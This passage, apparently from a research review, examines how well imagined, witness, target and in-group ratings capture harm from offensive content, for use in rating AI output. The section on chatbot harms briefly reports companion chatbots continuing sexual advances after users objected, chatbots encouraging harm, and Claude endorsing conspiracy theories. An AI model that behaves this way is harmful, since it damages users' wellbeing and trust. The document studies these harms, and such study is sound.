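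Part of the dispute was about what counts as a delay, and Levine's team ran an experiment to settle it that is useful for anyone measuring harm. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013), 94 people read a summary of a news story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among other people who read the whole story, those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not reliably lower than the forecast. Those who first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the story was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

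So the forecasters were roughly right or badly wrong depending on what happened in the next two minutes. A company that checked its raters' imagined scores against the reports of real targets would have the same problem. The raters might look accurate if Colin filled in a form as the laughter died down, but oversensitive if he did so after the cake.

The later answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their mood before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, participants' everyday mood was the same as before the attacks, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked about them. A fake sexual video could similarly leave its target's everyday mood unchanged but hurt them whenever somebody brings it up.

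### Imagined and real harassment

Very few researchers have compared how people imagine they would feel as targets with how real targets feel, because doing so means mistreating somebody. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, chose a mild form of mistreatment that they considered ethical. They asked 197 women, mostly about 19 years old, to imagine a job interview in which a 32-year-old man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The women wrote down how they would feel and what they would do.

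In the real version, the researchers advertised a research assistant job and filmed the interviews with a hidden camera. Of the 50 women who came, 25 got the same three questions mixed in with ordinary ones. The other 25 got equally surprising but non-sexual questions, such as whether people found them morbid. Afterwards the researchers told everyone the truth and let them withdraw their data.

| | Imagined the interview (197 women) | Were really asked (25 women) |
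|---|---|---|
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |
| Refused to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |

The women who imagined the interview expected anger and almost never mentioned fear, but fear was more common than anger among the women who were really asked. They therefore underestimated the harm from fear, whereas the impact bias would lead one to expect real targets to have the same feelings in a weaker form.

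Some of that difference comes from how the women reported their feelings. Those who imagined the interview described their feelings in their own words, while the interviewees rated their mood on a list that included fear. People tick more emotions than they think to write down, so the jump from 2% to 40% probably overstates the difference in fear. The list also included anger, so it can't explain the drop in anger, but that drop is based on only four angry women out of 25. The women who got the sexual questions were significantly more afraid than those who got the merely odd ones, so ordinary interview nerves don't explain the fear.

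The clearest result is about how the women responded. Most of those who imagined the interview thought they would challenge the interviewer. In the real interviews, 36% politely asked why he wanted to know, and four in five of those waited until the end, when he invited questions. The more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to confront him (a correlation of −0.40), but her anger made no difference. The interviewees had also applied for a job they presumably wanted, which is easy to overlook when imagining the interview.

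If raters make the same mistake about AI content, a scale that measures how *angry* they think a message would make them will miss much of its effect on people who depend on the sender. Subtracting half a point from every rating to correct for the impact bias would make the ratings understate that effect even more.

### Taking a perspective and asking for one

The instruction "Imagine this was aimed at you" lets raters answer as themselves. A company could instead ask them to "imagine you are Colin, and see it through his eyes." In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described several experiments of this second kind to 336 people, and 68% predicted that telling participants to take the other person's perspective would make them more accurate.

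Earlier research seemed to support them, but much of it confused being less self-centred with being more accurate. Suppose a rater would give the wheelchair joke a 2 for harm if it were about the rater, and Colin would give it a 5. Anything that raises the rater's guess will bring it closer to Colin's answer, even if the rater has learned nothing about him. If Colin would also give it a 2, the same change makes the guess worse. Researchers who only study topics on which people are known to disagree will mistake any shift away from the rater's own view for a better understanding of the other person. In one older study of married couples, husbands and wives would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their spouse agreed with them about everything.

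Eyal and colleagues separated the two by using tasks whose correct answer sometimes matched the participant's own view. Across 25 experiments, they compared people told to take the other person's perspective with people who made the same predictions without that instruction. In the first 15, participants read emotions from faces, eyes and postures, or told real smiles from fake ones and lies from truth. In the next nine, most participants predicted the tastes and opinions of a partner or of a stranger they had just met.

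Telling people to take another person's perspective made them less self-centred. In one task, a girl called Vicki leaves her violin in a blue box, and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is out. People told to take Vicki's perspective thought it less likely that she would look in the red box first. But over all 25 experiments, the instruction made people slightly less accurate, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

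One experiment is similar to the problem of the roast. After a short introduction, strangers in pairs, nearly all a man and a woman, each guessed how funny the other would find 12 sexist jokes, some about men and some about women. On a five-point scale, people without special instructions were wrong by 1.24 points on average, and those who tried to take the other person's perspective were wrong by 1.46.

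In these experiments, trying harder to see through someone's eyes didn't improve guesses about that person. This result has an important limit, because everyone in the comparison groups was already trying to predict another person's answer, as raters do in annotation projects that ask them to guess other people's labels. A rater told only to score a joke for harm may not think about Colin at all, so telling that rater to consider him could still bring in knowledge that would otherwise go unused.

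Asking people for their opinions made predictions more accurate. In the final experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for ten years on average.

| What the predictor did first | Average error | Confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever seemed best | 1.46 | 7.30 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life, as if living it | 1.71 | 7.05 |
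| Spent five minutes asking the partner about all 20 statements | 0.88 | 7.55 |

Unsurprisingly, people who had heard the answers could repeat them, even though they had to turn a spoken opinion into a number. Two other findings are more useful. Some predictors asked about only half of the statements, and they improved only on those. A company that asks disabled people about wheelchair jokes therefore shouldn't assume it knows what they think of jokes about blindness. Predictors who had asked were also hardly more confident than those who had guessed.

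In five experiments reported in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) had people estimate a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. They could watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures the stranger had seen. Looking at the pictures led to much more accurate estimates, but people underestimated how much it helped. They overestimated how much faces reveal and how much people's reactions to the same thing differ.

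Being in the other person's situation does help, then, if one is really in it. The people who saw the pictures got new information, whereas those who imagined their partner's day only rearranged what they already knew. This is a good reason to show raters the actual image or speech instead of a summary. Doing so helps less when the content is about a particular person. Raters looking at an upsetting photograph see what anyone else would see, but a joke about Colin's wheelchair doesn't put a rater who can walk in Colin's situation. Eyal and colleagues make a similar point about sighted people who put on a blindfold to learn what lifelong blindness is like.

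In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and co-workers, people predicted their own feelings about an unknown event. Their predictions were more accurate when they heard how another person had felt than when they learned the details of the event, though they expected the reverse. A rater who has to guess how a roast feels may learn more from one honest account by someone who has been roasted than from a longer description of the roast.

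### Naming the target's group

A company might try to help its raters by telling them about the target, for example that "Colin is a wheelchair user". More information usually makes forecasts of feelings less extreme and more accurate, but information about a person's group seems to do the opposite. In the five experiments of *Overcorrection for Social-Categorization Information Moderates Impact Bias in Affective Forecasting*, participants predicted how people would react to good and bad events in politics and sport. When they knew that someone was a Democrat or a Republican, for example, they predicted stronger feelings and were less accurate than when they didn't know the person's group. They made this mistake about members of their own group too.

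The researchers traced the mistake to stereotypes. Time pressure made the forecasts about labelled people less extreme, which suggests that participants began with a moderate guess and then adjusted it too far. The result may not carry over to insults about disability, because participants didn't predict reactions to insults and the labels were for parties and teams, which people choose. If it does, raters who learn that Colin uses a wheelchair will start to assume that any mention of it would hurt him, and he may find that assumption more tiresome than the joke.

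### When targets seem calm

A calm reaction may not mean that little harm was done, so much of this evidence doesn't by itself show that people exaggerate harm or that content rules are too strict.

The women in the real interviews looked calm, answered every question and smiled. Trained coders who studied the videos for Woodzicka and LaFrance found that the women who were asked the sexual questions spent longer smiling with only the mouth, which is not a sign of pleasure. The researchers interpret these smiles as attempts to appease a man who could give or refuse the women a job. The researchers add that US courts have often treated a woman's silence as evidence that she did not altogether mind. Colin's laughing along in front of the whole office would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

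People may also talk themselves out of distress. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on the experiment with the racist remarks, told Medical News Today that witnesses may cope with a slur by deciding it was a joke. A target could do the same and then sincerely report feeling fine. Shock can also delay a reaction until after people are asked how they feel.

Habit may also affect how much distress targets report. *Anticipated discrimination in daily life*, a ten-day diary study of 341 US adults, tested whether people who often expect discrimination show a smaller stress response when it comes. If they do, a survey taken right after an insult would record the least distress among the people who have been insulted most, and a rule based on those figures would protect them least.

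Distress is only one kind of harm. A woman who answers badly because an interviewer has asked about her bra may not get the job, whether or not she was upset. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2005), in *The Effects of Subtle Sexual Harassment on Women's Performance*, examined that possibility in a later experiment by measuring how well applicants performed in the interview instead of relying on how they said they felt. A fake video can likewise end someone's marriage or career before they have heard of it.

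### Using an imagined score

Imagined scores are most useful for ranking similar items. If raters overestimate the harm of every insult by about the same amount, the worst insult still gets the highest score. The ranking can stay correct even if the error grows with the harm. Errors grew in a similar way in a money experiment in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, where people predicted their feelings about small gains and losses fairly well but overestimated their feelings about large ones.

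Errors in imagined scores affect a cut-off more than a ranking. In an invented example, real targets would score three jokes 2, 3 and 4, while raters who imagine being the target score them 2, 4 and 6. The order is the same, but a company that blocks everything above 3.5 would block two jokes instead of one if it used the raters' scores. It also couldn't take the 6 to mean that most targets would be badly hurt.

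Even the ranking of items by harm becomes doubtful when the items hurt in different ways. Raters who foresee anger but overlook fear may rate a crude insult from a stranger as more harmful than a polite sexual message from a manager, and real targets might rate them the other way around. A low score from people imagining the experience is therefore weak evidence that a kind of content is harmless, especially when the target has something to lose by objecting.

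Raters may be predicting how it feels to be targeted, or they may be refusing consent, as many respondents did in the survey by Brigham and colleagues. Errors in predicting feelings matter much less if raters are refusing consent.

A company that wants to use imagined scores to estimate distress would have to check them. It could ask people who have been targets of such content the same question about a sample of the same items, at a stated time after the event, and calculate the error separately for insults, threats and sexual images. It couldn't instead keep only the raters who feel sure of their answers, because across the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, people's confidence was at best weakly related to their accuracy.

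## Ratings by people who have been targeted

A company could try hiring people who have been targets of abuse as raters, since they do not have to imagine it. Having been targeted is different from belonging to a group. A non-disabled man whose colleagues humiliated him at a leaving party knows something about roasts that a wheelchair user who has never been roasted may not. Group membership also affects ratings, as in *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset in which in-group and out-group raters disagreed about toxicity. A study therefore has to record experience and group membership separately to tell which of them matters. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of labelled Reddit comments, includes its annotators' personal experience of toxic language as well as their demographics.

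### Targets and witnesses

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate a total of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Participants saw 20 random comments without the surrounding conversation and answered the question "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers treated a rating of "moderately toxic" or worse as a judgment that the comment was toxic.

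After the rating task, 77% of participants said they had seen similar comments on the sites they used, and 29% said they had personally been the target of such comments. Having been a target multiplied the odds of calling a comment toxic by 1.483, while having witnessed such comments multiplied them by 0.780. The analysis controlled for participants' age, gender, race, religion, politics and LGBTQ+ status, among other things, so the higher odds for targets are not solely due to some groups attracting more abuse.

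Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A multiplier of 1.483 means that targets' odds of calling a comment toxic are 48% higher, not that they flag 48% more comments. Suppose people with neither experience call 30% of comments toxic (an invented figure). Their odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A target's odds are then 0.43 × 1.483, or about 0.64, which converts to a probability of 0.64/1.64, or 39%. In this example, targets flag nine more comments in every hundred.

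| Experience | Odds | Share of comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.43 | 30% |
| Witness only | 0.33 | 25% |
| Target only | 0.64 | 39% |
| Both | 0.50 | 33% |

Almost nobody fits the "target only" row, because people who have been targets of such comments have normally seen them too. The realistic comparison is between people with both experiences (33%) and people who have only been witnesses (25%). Past targets are close to people with no experience, while people who have only been witnesses differ from both groups. Since most participants had seen such comments, a company that recruits "ordinary" raters online may mainly be recruiting the more lenient kind.

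Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with whoever might be hurt, and that witnesses excuse a comment because they have seen worse. Both ideas are plausible, but these experiences were not randomly assigned, so there are other explanations. The question about being a target referred to "comments similar to the ones you reviewed". Someone who had just called 12 of 20 comments toxic might be quicker to remember an old rude reply as an attack, and the researchers acknowledge that question order may have affected the answers. People who take offence easily would also be more likely to rate comments as toxic and to remember being targets, even if being a target had no effect on their judgment.

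That explanation doesn't work for witnesses, because people who take offence easily should also remember seeing more abuse. But the people who have seen such comments include regular readers of 4chan, who presumably knew what the site was like when they chose it and may always have been tolerant of such comments. Desensitisation should also depend on how much abuse a person has seen, but the survey asked only whether they had seen any. A better test would follow people over time and compare their ratings of the same comments before and after somebody first attacked them.

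The researchers chose many comments on which raters disagree, so having been targeted probably affects ratings of obvious cases less. It seems to matter more for some kinds of abuse than for others. When participants had called a comment toxic to any degree, past targets had 1.592 times the odds of labelling it a threat but only 1.156 times the odds of labelling it an attack on someone's identity. Participants also said whether each comment should be allowed online, but the odds ratios concern toxicity, so they don't show whether past targets want platforms to remove more.

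### Authors and outsiders on the same posts

The past targets in that survey were judging comments aimed at other people. *You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021) examines how people classify their own experiences. It uses posts from TalkLife, a peer-support app on which about 70% of users are between 15 and 24. Users choose a category for each post, such as Bullying or Family. The researchers took 1,200 posts from the Bullying category and 200 from each of four others, leaving out posts that contained the word "bully". Five undergraduates then sorted the 2,000 posts and, after discussing the doubtful cases, counted only 535 as bullying.

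The researchers trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new posts, half of them from the Bullying category. They treated the author's category as the correct answer. In the table, recall is the share of posts categorized as bullying by their authors that the classifier flagged, and precision is the share of flagged posts that their authors had categorized as bullying. The figures are for logistic regression, a common type of classifier, and are averages over two versions of the training data.

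| Labels used for training | Recall | Precision | Wrongly flagged, per 100 other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' | 0.72 | 0.61 | 49 |
| Outside annotators' | 0.29 | 0.80 | 9 |

The classifier trained on outsiders' labels missed most of what authors considered bullying, but it and the classifier trained on authors' labels had almost the same overall accuracy, at 61% and 60%. Training on the authors' labels made the classifier much more likely to flag a post, but not much better at telling bullying from other posts. The better choice depends on which mistakes do more harm. Kim and colleagues recommend the authors' perspective for a support service that must not overlook people in trouble, and the outsiders' perspective for an online game where rough language is normal and a wrongful ban is the bigger worry.

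The comparison also favoured the authors because the researchers never tested either classifier against the outsiders' labels. The annotators had agreed to count any post they were unsure about as "not bullying", which lowered their total of bullying posts.

A more basic limit is that the writers were labelling their own accounts of events, not the attacks themselves. In one post in the Bullying category, the writer protests that a short skirt doesn't give anyone permission to touch the person wearing it. The writer may have been groped, or may have been angry about something in the news. Someone might choose "Bullying" from a menu because it happened to them, or because they want to hear from people who know about it. The study is good evidence that outsiders overlook experiences that writers only hint at, but it doesn't show that outsiders would misjudge the abusive messages if they saw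 them.

### Young people's own messages

Afsaneh Razi and Pamela Wisniewski, who both worked on the TalkLife study, later helped run a study of the messages themselves. In *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024) asked 100 young people in the United States, aged 13 to 21, to upload their private Instagram conversations and flag anything that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Six undergraduate research assistants, most of them only a few years older, applied the same definition to the same conversations.

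The researchers compared the flags on images, video and audio. The young people flagged 41 items. The assistants flagged 645 but missed 29 of those 41. Relying on cautious outsiders and accepting some false alarms would not have caught most of what troubled the people in the conversations.

The young people and the assistants flagged different kinds of items. Of the items the young people flagged, 88% targeted them personally, compared with 13% of the items the assistants flagged. More than half of the assistants' items were jokes, often sexual ones. Where the researchers knew who had sent an item, friends had sent 90% of those the assistants flagged and 3% of those the young people flagged. In one conversation, somebody sent a participant 13 photos of themselves and kept asking for a rating of their looks, even after being asked to stop. The assistants saw the photos as ordinary selfies,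 but the participant called it harassment.

Park and colleagues link the assistants' strictness to the third-person effect. The assistants may have felt that teenagers needed protection from jokes they themselves could shrug off, but the researchers didn't ask them about this. Differences in procedure also partly explain the strictness. Two assistants read each conversation, so each item had two chances to be flagged, while participants marked individual messages only in conversations they had already called unsafe.

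The young people were not always the targets, either. Some had sent videos of themselves smoking marijuana or shared screenshots of themselves harassing somebody else, and they flagged none of this. If someone harasses a classmate and sees nothing wrong with it, being part of the conversation is no reason to trust their rating over an outsider's. Even real targets may be too relaxed about people they like. Park and colleagues point to earlier research in which young people found some risks from friends harder to deal with than risks from strangers.

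Outsiders were stricter than insiders in this study and more lenient in the TalkLife one, but in both they seem to have relied on what was explicit. They overlooked bullying that a writer only hinted at, and they objected to a dirty joke that its recipient found funny. Adding a point to every outsider's harm rating would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. In Colin's case, a rater who considers only the words could flag a wheelchair joke he has told for years and allow a remark about punctuality that everyone in the office knows is cruel.

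People who judge their own messages can also be very selective. In *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), LGBTQ+ participants flagged 1,468 of the 216,332 messages in 808 of their conversations as unsafe, which is less than 1%.

### How badly targets say they were hurt

Gualdo and colleagues (2015), whose work Kim and colleagues summarise, found that victims of cyberbullying often said it had affected them less than bullies anticipated, unless they were also being bullied offline. The study compared victims with bullies, so it doesn't show that bystanders overestimate the harm.

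A more recent survey collected scores from targets but not from onlookers. Hakami, Shafin and colleagues (2025), in *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms*, surveyed 230 students at a US university, of whom 116 had experienced online abuse such as threats, blackmail or hate speech. Those 116 scored the worst instance of each kind of abuse from 1 ("It did not affect me at all") to 5 ("I was irreparably affected and am still feeling the effects"). The researchers placed 81 of them in a low-impact group (scores of 1 or 2) and 19 in a high-impact group (scores of 4 or 5).

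These ratings may understate the harm of online abuse, because the middle of the scale reads "It affected me but I was able to move on", which mixes how much the abuse hurt with how well the person recovered. Someone who was terrified for a week and then felt better has no obvious score to choose. In follow-up interviews with 15 people who had given scores of 3 or more, most still felt anxious whatever their score, including people whose scores indicated that they had moved on.

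Some respondents may also have given low scores because they were used to abuse. Of the 51 students who had not reported their abuse to the platform, 20 said it wasn't severe enough and 15 said they were used to it. Being used to it could mean that the abuse no longer hurts, or that the person has stopped expecting anything better. The sample probably lowered the average as well, because about three quarters of the respondents were men, who rated the impact of their abuse at 1.83 on average, while women rated theirs at 2.39.

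### Who answers, and what they remember

Targets who are easy to find and ask for ratings may not be typical. In the survey by Hakami and colleagues, 58% of the high-impact group had reported abuse to the platform, against 44% of the low-impact group. A company that learns about abuse only from reports would therefore hear disproportionately from people who were badly hurt. Shame can have the opposite effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that embarrassment or fear of further harm can stop people from reporting AI-enabled abuse, and that systematic data on the severity of harm from AI-generated content remain limited.

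Recruiting from the general public avoids the dependence on reports, but it requires screening many people. The same report cites a survey in ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate imagery of them without their consent. At that rate, finding 500 such targets would require screening about 23,000 people, and some targets would not know that the images existed. Surveying people regardless of whether they have been targeted is much easier. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites a survey by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people they depict. That figure reflects the views of young people in general, not the experiences of those depicted.

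Memory may be a smaller problem than selection, at least for broad kinds of experience. According to *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025), young people's survey answers about the risks they had faced matched the messages they flagged fairly well. The match was poor for self-harm. The group that reported the most self-harm offline flagged no messages about digital self-harm but more sexual conversations. Even a good match shows only that people are consistent, because the same person supplied both the survey answers and the flags.

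### People harmed by chatbots

No study published by December 2026 appears to have had both people harmed by AI output and onlookers rate that output on the same scale. Researchers have instead collected accounts from the people harmed or studied their conversations. In most of this work, the person harmed is the chatbot's user.

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot. They used a language model to help pick out 800 reviews that complained of unwanted sexual behaviour. In 22% of these, users described advances that continued after they had objected. The reviews show what upset people but not how severe it was relative to other harms, because nobody scored it. The researchers kept only negative reviews, so users who welcomed the flirting were missing. They also dropped the longest reviews to save money, which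 may have removed some of the most detailed complaints.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 reports from people who said that a chatbot had damaged their mental health, and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew such a person. A support group collected the reports, and clinicians coded what each one mentioned.

| Mentioned in the report | People affected | Relatives and others |
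|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight (not recognising that one is unwell) | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Relatives described more damage to the person's life, while the people affected said more about what the chatbot did and how hard it was to stop. Each group probably reported what it could see. But the two groups described different cases and filled in different forms. Some of the gaps may come from the questions, since the relatives' form asked directly about isolation. The relatives' cases may also have been worse. Four of their reports described a suicide, which the person affected could not have reported.

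Chat logs don't rely on users' memories, but so far researchers have not asked the users to label them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages for features such as delusional thinking, and the researchers checked a sample of 560. If they had asked even a few of the 19 which replies harmed them, they could have compared the users' judgments directly with those of outsiders, although rereading the conversations might have distressed the users.

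Users might not recognise that a conversation has harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an analysis that used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs or on words that were not really their own. Users who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude often came back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed still believed it, even when they had lost money or a relationship as a result. If the researchers had asked both groups to rate their conversations for harm, the second group might well have given lower scores.

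## Ratings by members of the targeted group

Actual targets are hard to find, so a developer who wants something close to the target's view can recruit people who share the target's group. For the roast, that means asking wheelchair users who have never met Colin. In the studies so far, these in-group raters sometimes see more harm than other people and sometimes less, but often their ratings hardly differ.

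### Stricter on average, with exceptions

*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best support for the usual expectation. The paper analyses about 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. Some 10,000 people had rated the comments on ten aspects of hate speech, such as insult, humiliation and dehumanisation, and recorded which groups each comment targeted.

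Raw averages would have been misleading, because different people rated different comments. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that can separate the quality of an essay from the strictness of the examiner. For any two neighbouring points on a rating scale, their model is

log(chance of the higher rating ÷ chance of the lower rating) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*

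Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how extreme the aspect is (genocide is more extreme than disrespect), *α* is how reluctant the rater is to give high ratings, and *τ* is a constant for that step on the scale. Raters were more likely to find elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group, an effect these four terms don't account for.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) uses the same collection of comments to compare narrower groups. It draws on 135,556 labels from 8,472 raters, who said whether each comment contained hate, did not, or might. In 29 comparisons, members of a group and outsiders judged the same posts about that group. Members were stricter in ten and more lenient in six, and the difference was not statistically significant in the other 13. The threshold for significance was fairly generous.

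To measure how lopsided the disagreements were, they calculated

*I* = (*H* − *L*) ÷ (*H* + *L*)

where *H* counts the disagreements in which the in-group label was the more severe one and *L* counts those in which it was the less severe one. In most of the comparisons, *I* lay between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, in-group raters are the stricter side in about 62 of every 100 disagreements and the more lenient side in the other 38. The gaps were larger for transgender, elderly and Mormon raters. This collection can't settle Colin's case, because it records which comments targeted disabled people but not which raters were disabled.

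The answer also depends on how researchers draw the groups. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, compared white raters with raters of colour, using 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour from the same source. White raters gave slightly higher hate scores. This division counts an Asian rater as an insider when the comment is about Black people, so the result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. Raters' race also slightly changed which kinds of wording raised their scores, which explained 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for what the two groups had in common. All three teams used the same collection of comments, so their results are not independent.

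For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google chose 25,500 comments from news sites. A third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five raters from neither group (the control pool) judged every comment. They labelled it for toxicity, defined as being "likely to make people leave a discussion", and for insults, threats and other specific faults. The table gives each group's odds of choosing a more severe label, relative to the control pool.

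| Label | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Attack on someone's identity | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these ratios are close to 1, and a ratio of exactly 1 would mean no difference. They apparently cover all the comments, two thirds of which were not about the rater's own group, so they may understate the difference for the comments that were.

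Sharp disagreements on individual comments also cancel out in the small averages. On about one comment in eight, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. One commenter complained that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter predicted, sarcastically, that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did.

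The same happened with LGBTQ raters. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments with the widest gaps, and with five raters on each side, some wide gaps will occur by chance. But chance would not explain why 71% of the comments with wide gaps mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched exactly.

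### Missed and amplified harm

The creators of *ModelCitizens* gave the two kinds of disagreement names. Missed harm is content that in-group raters call harmful and out-group raters do not. Amplified harm is content that out-group raters call harmful and in-group raters do not. If each is a share of all posts, then

disagreement = amplified harm + missed harm

out-group's extra flags = amplified harm − missed harm

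Suppose that 15 of 100 posts are cases of amplified harm and 12 are cases of missed harm. Out-group raters flag only three more posts than in-group raters, but the two groups disagree about 27. Anyone who compares only the totals will wrongly conclude that it makes little difference which group a company hires.

*ModelCitizens* is unusually relevant to AI content because a language model wrote the statements that people rated. It took 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written remarks about minorities, used GPT-4o to write hostile and harmless Reddit conversations around them, and kept 4,302 of the results. ToxiGen records which group each statement is about, and the recruitment site Prolific records its members' ethnicity, religion, sex and sexuality, so the researchers could match raters to posts. They recruited 828 people in the United States and collected three in-group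 and three out-group ratings for each item.

Raters scored how "toxic, offensive or harmful" the comment was to the named community from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. Out-group raters were therefore estimating the effect on other people, which is close to giving a predicted-target rating. Amplified harm in this dataset may mean that outsiders overestimate how much a community minds, rather than that they are more easily offended themselves.

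The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and the direction depended on whom the post was about.

| Posts about | How out-group raters compared with in-group raters |
|---|---|
| Asian people | Lower ratings; mostly missed harm |
| Black people, LGBTQ+ people, women | Higher ratings; more amplified harm |
| Jewish people | More amplified harm |
| Latino, Mexican and Muslim people | Missed and amplified harm roughly balanced |

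The researchers suggest that Americans have become especially alert to offence against some groups and so overestimate it. The reverse result for Asian people may have to do with stereotypes that outsiders hear as jokes or compliments, but that is a guess.

The raters' sex could also explain some of the amplified harm in posts about Jewish people. Nine in ten of the Jewish raters were men, and male raters saw less harm than female raters in the deepfake survey by Eaton and colleagues.

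Nor does the whole 27.5% come from group membership, because small panels disagree anyway. Take a post that 30% of people in *every* group would call toxic. The chance that at least two of three raters do so is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Two such panels, each deciding by majority, would reach different verdicts about 34% of the time (2 × 0.216 × 0.784). Chance would produce far less disagreement on clear-cut posts, so the true share due to chance is below 34%. The proper comparison would be how often two panels of in-group raters disagree with each other. However, the consistent directions in the table are the more important result, and chance can't easily explain them.

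Adding a conversation around the statement reduced disagreement between in-group and out-group raters for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because out-group raters missed more harm. A conversation may give out-group raters a reason to excuse a remark, while in-group raters recognise where the conversation is heading.

### What in-group labels add to a model

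The researchers then trained three versions of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different set of labels. They tested each version on 669 new items, treating the in-group raters' verdict as correct.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group raters' | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups together | 74.9% |
| In-group raters' | 75.2% |

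Using in-group labels gained 2.9 percentage points over out-group labels (about 19 of the 669 items) and 0.3 points over the combined labels (about two items). The in-group version had an advantage because agreeing with in-group raters raised the test score.

*ModelCitizens* concludes that in-group labels should be the gold standard. Its figures support a weaker recommendation to include in-group raters without necessarily excluding everybody else. Combined labels gave good results, but half of the combined panel belonged to the targeted group. An ordinary crowd contains few Muslims or Jews, so these results don't show that an ordinary crowd is good enough.

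Goyal and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a separate classifier on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a standard set of test cases, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the control, and the one trained on African American raters' labels did worse. On a large set of news comments, the order was reversed.

### Changing the target instead of the rater

Researchers cannot randomly assign group membership, such as being a woman, so most of these studies compare people who also differ in many other ways. In *Bystanders’ perceptions on online hate speech*, Pabian (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning whether participants read hostile comments about their own groups or the opposite ones. Each of the 633 participants, Dutch-speaking adults aged 18 to 25, read two news headlines, each followed by a reader's comment. One comment stereotyped an age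 group and the other stereotyped men or women. Because about half the participants were women and half were men, any difference in nastiness between the comments about men and those about women should roughly even out.

Participants rated each comment from 1 to 7 on how "offensive", "hostile" and "hurtful" it was. They also said whether they would report it or publicly contradict it.

| Comment stereotyped | Offensiveness: own group / other group | Willingness to act: own group / other group |
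|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 5.60 / 5.33 | 3.91 / 3.30 |
| An age group | 4.77 / 4.74 | 3.36 / 3.23 |

The article's abstract reports that people found comments about their own group more offensive, but this effect appeared only for gender and was not significant across age and gender comments combined. Inattention could explain some of the difference between age and gender, since 22% of participants misremembered whether the comment had attacked their own age group and only about 4% made that mistake about gender. But excluding participants who failed these checks did not change the conclusions.

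Sharing the target's gender had more than twice as much effect on willingness to act (0.61 points) as on offensiveness ratings (0.27 points). A company may therefore find a wider gap between groups if it asks raters whether they would report a comment than if it asks them how offensive the comment is.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

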